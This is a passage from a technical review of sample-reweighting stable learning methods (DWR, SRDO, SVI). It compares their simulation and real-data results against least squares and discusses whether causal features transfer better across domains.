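With ten covariates, the average error of least squares rose as the training link got stronger, while that of DWR hardly changed, so DWR's advantage grew from 2% at r = 1.5 to 16% at r = 2. However, among models trained at r = 1.7, least squares predicted better in test environments with r above 1.3, where V kept its usual link to the outcome, and DWR predicted much better where r was below −1.3.

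The benefit for V's coefficients shrinks quickly as covariates are added. DWR cuts the error on V by 79% with 10 covariates, 39% with 20 and 8% with 40. Forty covariates have 780 pairwise covariances, which is a lot to remove with 2,000 samples. The stability error still falls by almost half at 40 covariates, possibly because only four of the 20 unstable covariates change their link to the outcome between environments. Reducing the coefficients of those four would steady the predictions even if the other 16 stayed noisy.

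The errors in the slopes on the stable covariates suggest that the weights were far from ideal. If the covariates were independent with means of zero, the omitted product would not affect these slopes. But with ten covariates and r = 1.7, the errors on the five slopes add up to 0.578 with 1,000 samples and 0.614 with 4,000. Since more data did not help, either some dependence remained that covariances do not measure, or DWR biased the slopes by learning the weights and coefficients together.

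### Strongly correlated covariates

Shen and colleagues tested whether SRDO improves the slopes when pairs of covariates are highly correlated. They simulated ten normal covariates in five pairs, all of which affect the outcome, and varied the correlation within pairs at test. With a training correlation of 0.9, they report:

| Training samples | Coefficient error, least squares | Coefficient error, SRDO | Average prediction error, least squares | Average prediction error, SRDO |
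|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.241 | 3.421 | 1.382 | 1.385 |
| 1,000 | 2.964 | 2.544 | 1.476 | 1.225 |
| 2,000 | 3.184 | 2.810 | 1.613 | 1.384 |
| 10,000 | 3.168 | 2.762 | 1.574 | 1.269 |

SRDO produced worse coefficients than least squares at 500 samples and better ones at 1,000 or more. This fits the trade-off between bias and noise that Shen and colleagues derived.

However, the printed design cannot produce these results. Its omitted term is b(X) = v·X, where v is the direction in which the covariates vary least. This term is linear, so the training outcome is (β + v)·X plus noise and the linear model is correct. Weights that depend only on X therefore leave the average slopes at β + v. Shen and colleagues measure the error from β, so no such weighting can bring the average error below the sum of the absolute entries of v. With 10,000 samples, least squares is close to that limit, because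 each of its slopes has a standard error of about 0.02. SRDO's error of 2.762 is well below the limit, so the code probably used a different omitted term. Unless that term is known, it is hard to say which conditions the simulation satisfied.

### When least squares does better

Later papers by some of the same researchers report less favourable results for DWR and SRDO. In 2022 Yu and colleagues set the correlation among the stable covariates to 0.9, which makes full decorrelation difficult. They compared both methods with their own, Sparse Variable Independence (SVI), which alternates between selection and reweighting. In 2025 Yu and colleagues ran a similar design and a harder one in which the unstable covariates are also strongly correlated. All the designs omit S₁S₂S₃, and the table gives average errors across test environments on both sides of the reversal.

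| Source | Correlation within S, within V | Training r | Samples | Least squares | DWR | SRDO | SVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.9, 0.1 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 0.435 | 0.586 | 0.601 | 0.356 |
| 2022 | 0.9, 0.1 | 2.5 | 2,000 | 0.428 | 0.421 | 0.433 | 0.357 |
| 2025 | 0.9, 0.1 | 2.1 | 1,000 | 0.393 | 0.600 | 0.405 | 0.376 |
| 2025 | 0.9, 0.1 | 2.1 | 15,000 | 0.382 | 0.391 | 0.428 | 0.409 |
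| 2025 | 0.7, 0.7 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 0.602 | 0.861 | 0.488 | 0.706 |
| 2025 | 0.7, 0.7 | 2.5 | 2,000 | 0.602 | 0.682 | 0.496 | 0.458 |

In the first row, DWR and SRDO have higher errors than least squares even in the worst test environment (0.676 and 0.698, against 0.572). Their standard deviations are still smaller (0.043 and 0.040, against 0.084) because they predict badly in every environment. A low stability error is therefore a reason to prefer a method only if its average error is also low. Yu and colleagues found that DWR's effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of the actual sample size, which would leave about 100 samples out of 1,000.

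SVI did best in the 2022 simulations, and Yu and colleagues also tested its parts separately. With 1,000 samples, the error was 0.498 for selection without weights and 0.586 for DWR without selection, both worse than least squares. One round of weighting followed by selection reduced the error to 0.374, and the full loop reduced it to 0.356. Almost all of the gain came from combining the two steps, which supports using weights to choose covariates and then fitting a separate model for prediction.

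No method performs best in every design. When the unstable covariates are also correlated, SVI performs worse than least squares at 1,000 samples and better at 2,000, while SRDO performs better than least squares at both sizes. In the 2025 design with a correlation of 0.9 within S, SVI had a larger error with 15,000 samples than with 1,000, which is hard to explain by sample size alone.

With ten sets of weights, Sample Weight Averaging, the 2025 paper's method, lowered the average error in 23 of the 24 linear comparisons, but the gain was often too small to change the ranking. With 1,000 samples and a correlation of 0.9 within S, it reduced DWR's error from 0.600 to 0.507, still well above least squares' 0.393. With 15,000 samples, it reduced SVI's error from 0.409 to 0.340, the lowest in that setting. The table contains at least one mistake, since one of its maximum errors is smaller than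 the corresponding average.

Averaging helped more when both the outcome and the fitted model were neural networks. With 25,000 samples and r = 2, an ordinary network had an average error of 0.249, SRDO 0.231, and SRDO with averaged weights 0.151. The non-linear version of SVI reached 0.126 without averaging. For the methods in both papers, most non-linear results in the 2025 table are identical to those in the 2022 table, so they don't count as a second test.

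He and colleagues compared their own random-weighting method with DWR and SRDO. In their data, the stable covariates S explain about 85% of the variance of a typical unstable covariate V before selection. Removing such strong dependence requires extreme weights, and they had only 1,000 training samples. SRDO's mean squared error stayed within about 3% of ordinary training's in all six settings, and with 30 covariates the two were almost identical (0.5884 and 0.5883). DWR did better than ordinary training in five settings and worse in one. He and colleagues conclude that both methods work if the weights make the covariates independent, but can do harm when such weights are hard to learn.

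Peng Cui co-authored all six papers, so their agreement is not independent replication. Their disagreements are still informative, because a team that developed DWR and SRDO has little reason to understate how well those methods work, though it does have a reason to favor its newest one.

### Real data

In the real-data experiments, researchers train a model in one environment and test it in others. None of these experiments establishes that the outcome depends on the covariates in the same way in every environment, and the way the researchers divided the data often gives reason to doubt that a condition for recovering a stable predictor holds.

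| Outcome | Trained on | Tested on | Condition in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | One US state | Ten states | No hidden causes: the covariates describe only the weather |
| House prices | Houses built 1900–1919 | Six building periods up to 2015 | Same range of values: building year is a covariate |
| Reaction to advertisements | Users in their twenties | Five age groups | Same range of values: age is a covariate |
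| Income | White women | Other combinations of race and sex | Same range of values, or no hidden causes |
| Five census tasks | Alabama or South Carolina | The other 49 states | No concept shift |

Kuang and colleagues predicted fine dust levels from temperature, humidity, pressure and wind. DWR did worse than the lasso and the other baselines in states whose weather resembled that of the training state, and better in the states whose weather differed most. This is the expected trade-off, but their measure of difference compares only the average of each covariate. Two states can have the same average weather but differ in how wind and humidity are related, for example, which is the kind of difference that matters for decorrelation. Dust also depends on traffic and industry, which are not among the covariates. Kuang and colleagues also tuned the methods on data from four states, so the comparison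 used more than the single environment that decorrelation is supposed to need.

Shen and colleagues predicted the prices of houses sold in King County, Washington, from 16 covariates. SRDO had the lowest average error, performing about as well as the other methods on houses from the first two building periods and much better on those from the last four. But every test period after the first contains building years that never occur in training, so the theorems do not apply. The lasso and elastic net, which shrink coefficients without weighting samples, also clearly beat least squares. Least squares therefore probably did worse partly because its coefficients were noisy, and a method can reduce that noise without identifying any stable covariates.

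Shen and colleagues' advertising data from WeChat have 56 covariates per user, including age. All methods did worse on older groups. SRDO helped most where the age difference was large, but its overall gain was moderate. They suggest that the covariates were less strongly correlated than in the house data, so there was less correlation for SRDO to remove.

The later papers reuse the house data and add an income task. In 2022 Yu and colleagues found that SVI had lower errors than the other methods in four of the five later building periods. For income, the methods performed about equally on women of other races, while SVI lost the least accuracy on men. If sex is a covariate, its range of values changes because the training data include no men. If it isn't, sex may act as a hidden cause of income. Either way, the result doesn't show that SVI did better for the reasons in the theorems. In experiments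 by He and colleagues, some methods did worse than ordinary training on the house data.

In 2025 Yu and colleagues added the census tasks and found that averaging improved every weighting method on all five. That comparison shows that averaged weights are better than a single set, but it doesn't test whether weighting beats ordinary training. Concept shift is also common between populations in census data, as an earlier section described.

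Two of the papers use images of digits whose colour agrees with the label in most training images and disagrees in most test images. Whether this is covariate shift depends on whether the researchers flip some of the labels before or after colouring the digits. He and colleagues describe colouring the digits first and then flipping labels at random. Colour then adds no information about the label once the shape is known, so this is covariate shift. With 25% of labels flipped and 10% of colours mismatched, shape predicts the label 75% of the time and colour 70%. A sufficiently flexible model would therefore rely on shape even without sample weights, so He and colleagues used a small network that could not recognise the shapes well. In the standard version of the dataset, described earlier, the colours are based on the flipped labels. Colour therefore belongs to the minimal stable variable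 set, and the theorem does not imply that decorrelation will remove it.

A cleaner test on real data would use pairs of environments with the same range of covariate values and little concept shift, as measured on labelled data from both. If researchers also reported how much dependence among the covariates remained after weighting, they could tell whether a poor result came from the weights, from a small covariate shift or from the theory's assumptions.

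### Do causal features transfer better?

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the related idea that models should use only causes of the outcome if they have to work in new domains. They compared models trained on causal features with models trained on all features in 16 tabular tasks from areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, the models with all features were more accurate in the new domains. Using only causal features also did not reduce the loss of accuracy between domains.

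This is evidence against a common motivation for stable learning, but it doesn't contradict the theorems. The minimal stable variable set can include features that are not causes, and under covariate shift a flexible model with enough data loses nothing by using all features. If the causal features had included the whole minimal set, a flexible model should have predicted just as well from them alone. Models using all features consistently did better, which suggests that the discarded features carried information about the outcome, either as its effects or as signs of unrecorded causes.

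The smoking example from the previous section can produce the same pattern. When people smoke more in a new town, the predictor that also uses finger colour stays more accurate than the one that uses only age, and its error rises less. But it does worse if the link between smoking and finger colour reverses. The results suggest that such reversals did not dominate in the 16 tasks.

Nastl and Hardt compare feature sets, so their results do not show whether independence weights improve a misspecified linear model. The results do weaken the case for dropping a predictive feature only as a precaution. The case for a smaller set is stronger when data are scarce, which is the setting *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) studies. An analyst with labelled data from a second environment can train one model on the selected covariates and another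 on all of them, then test both in that environment.
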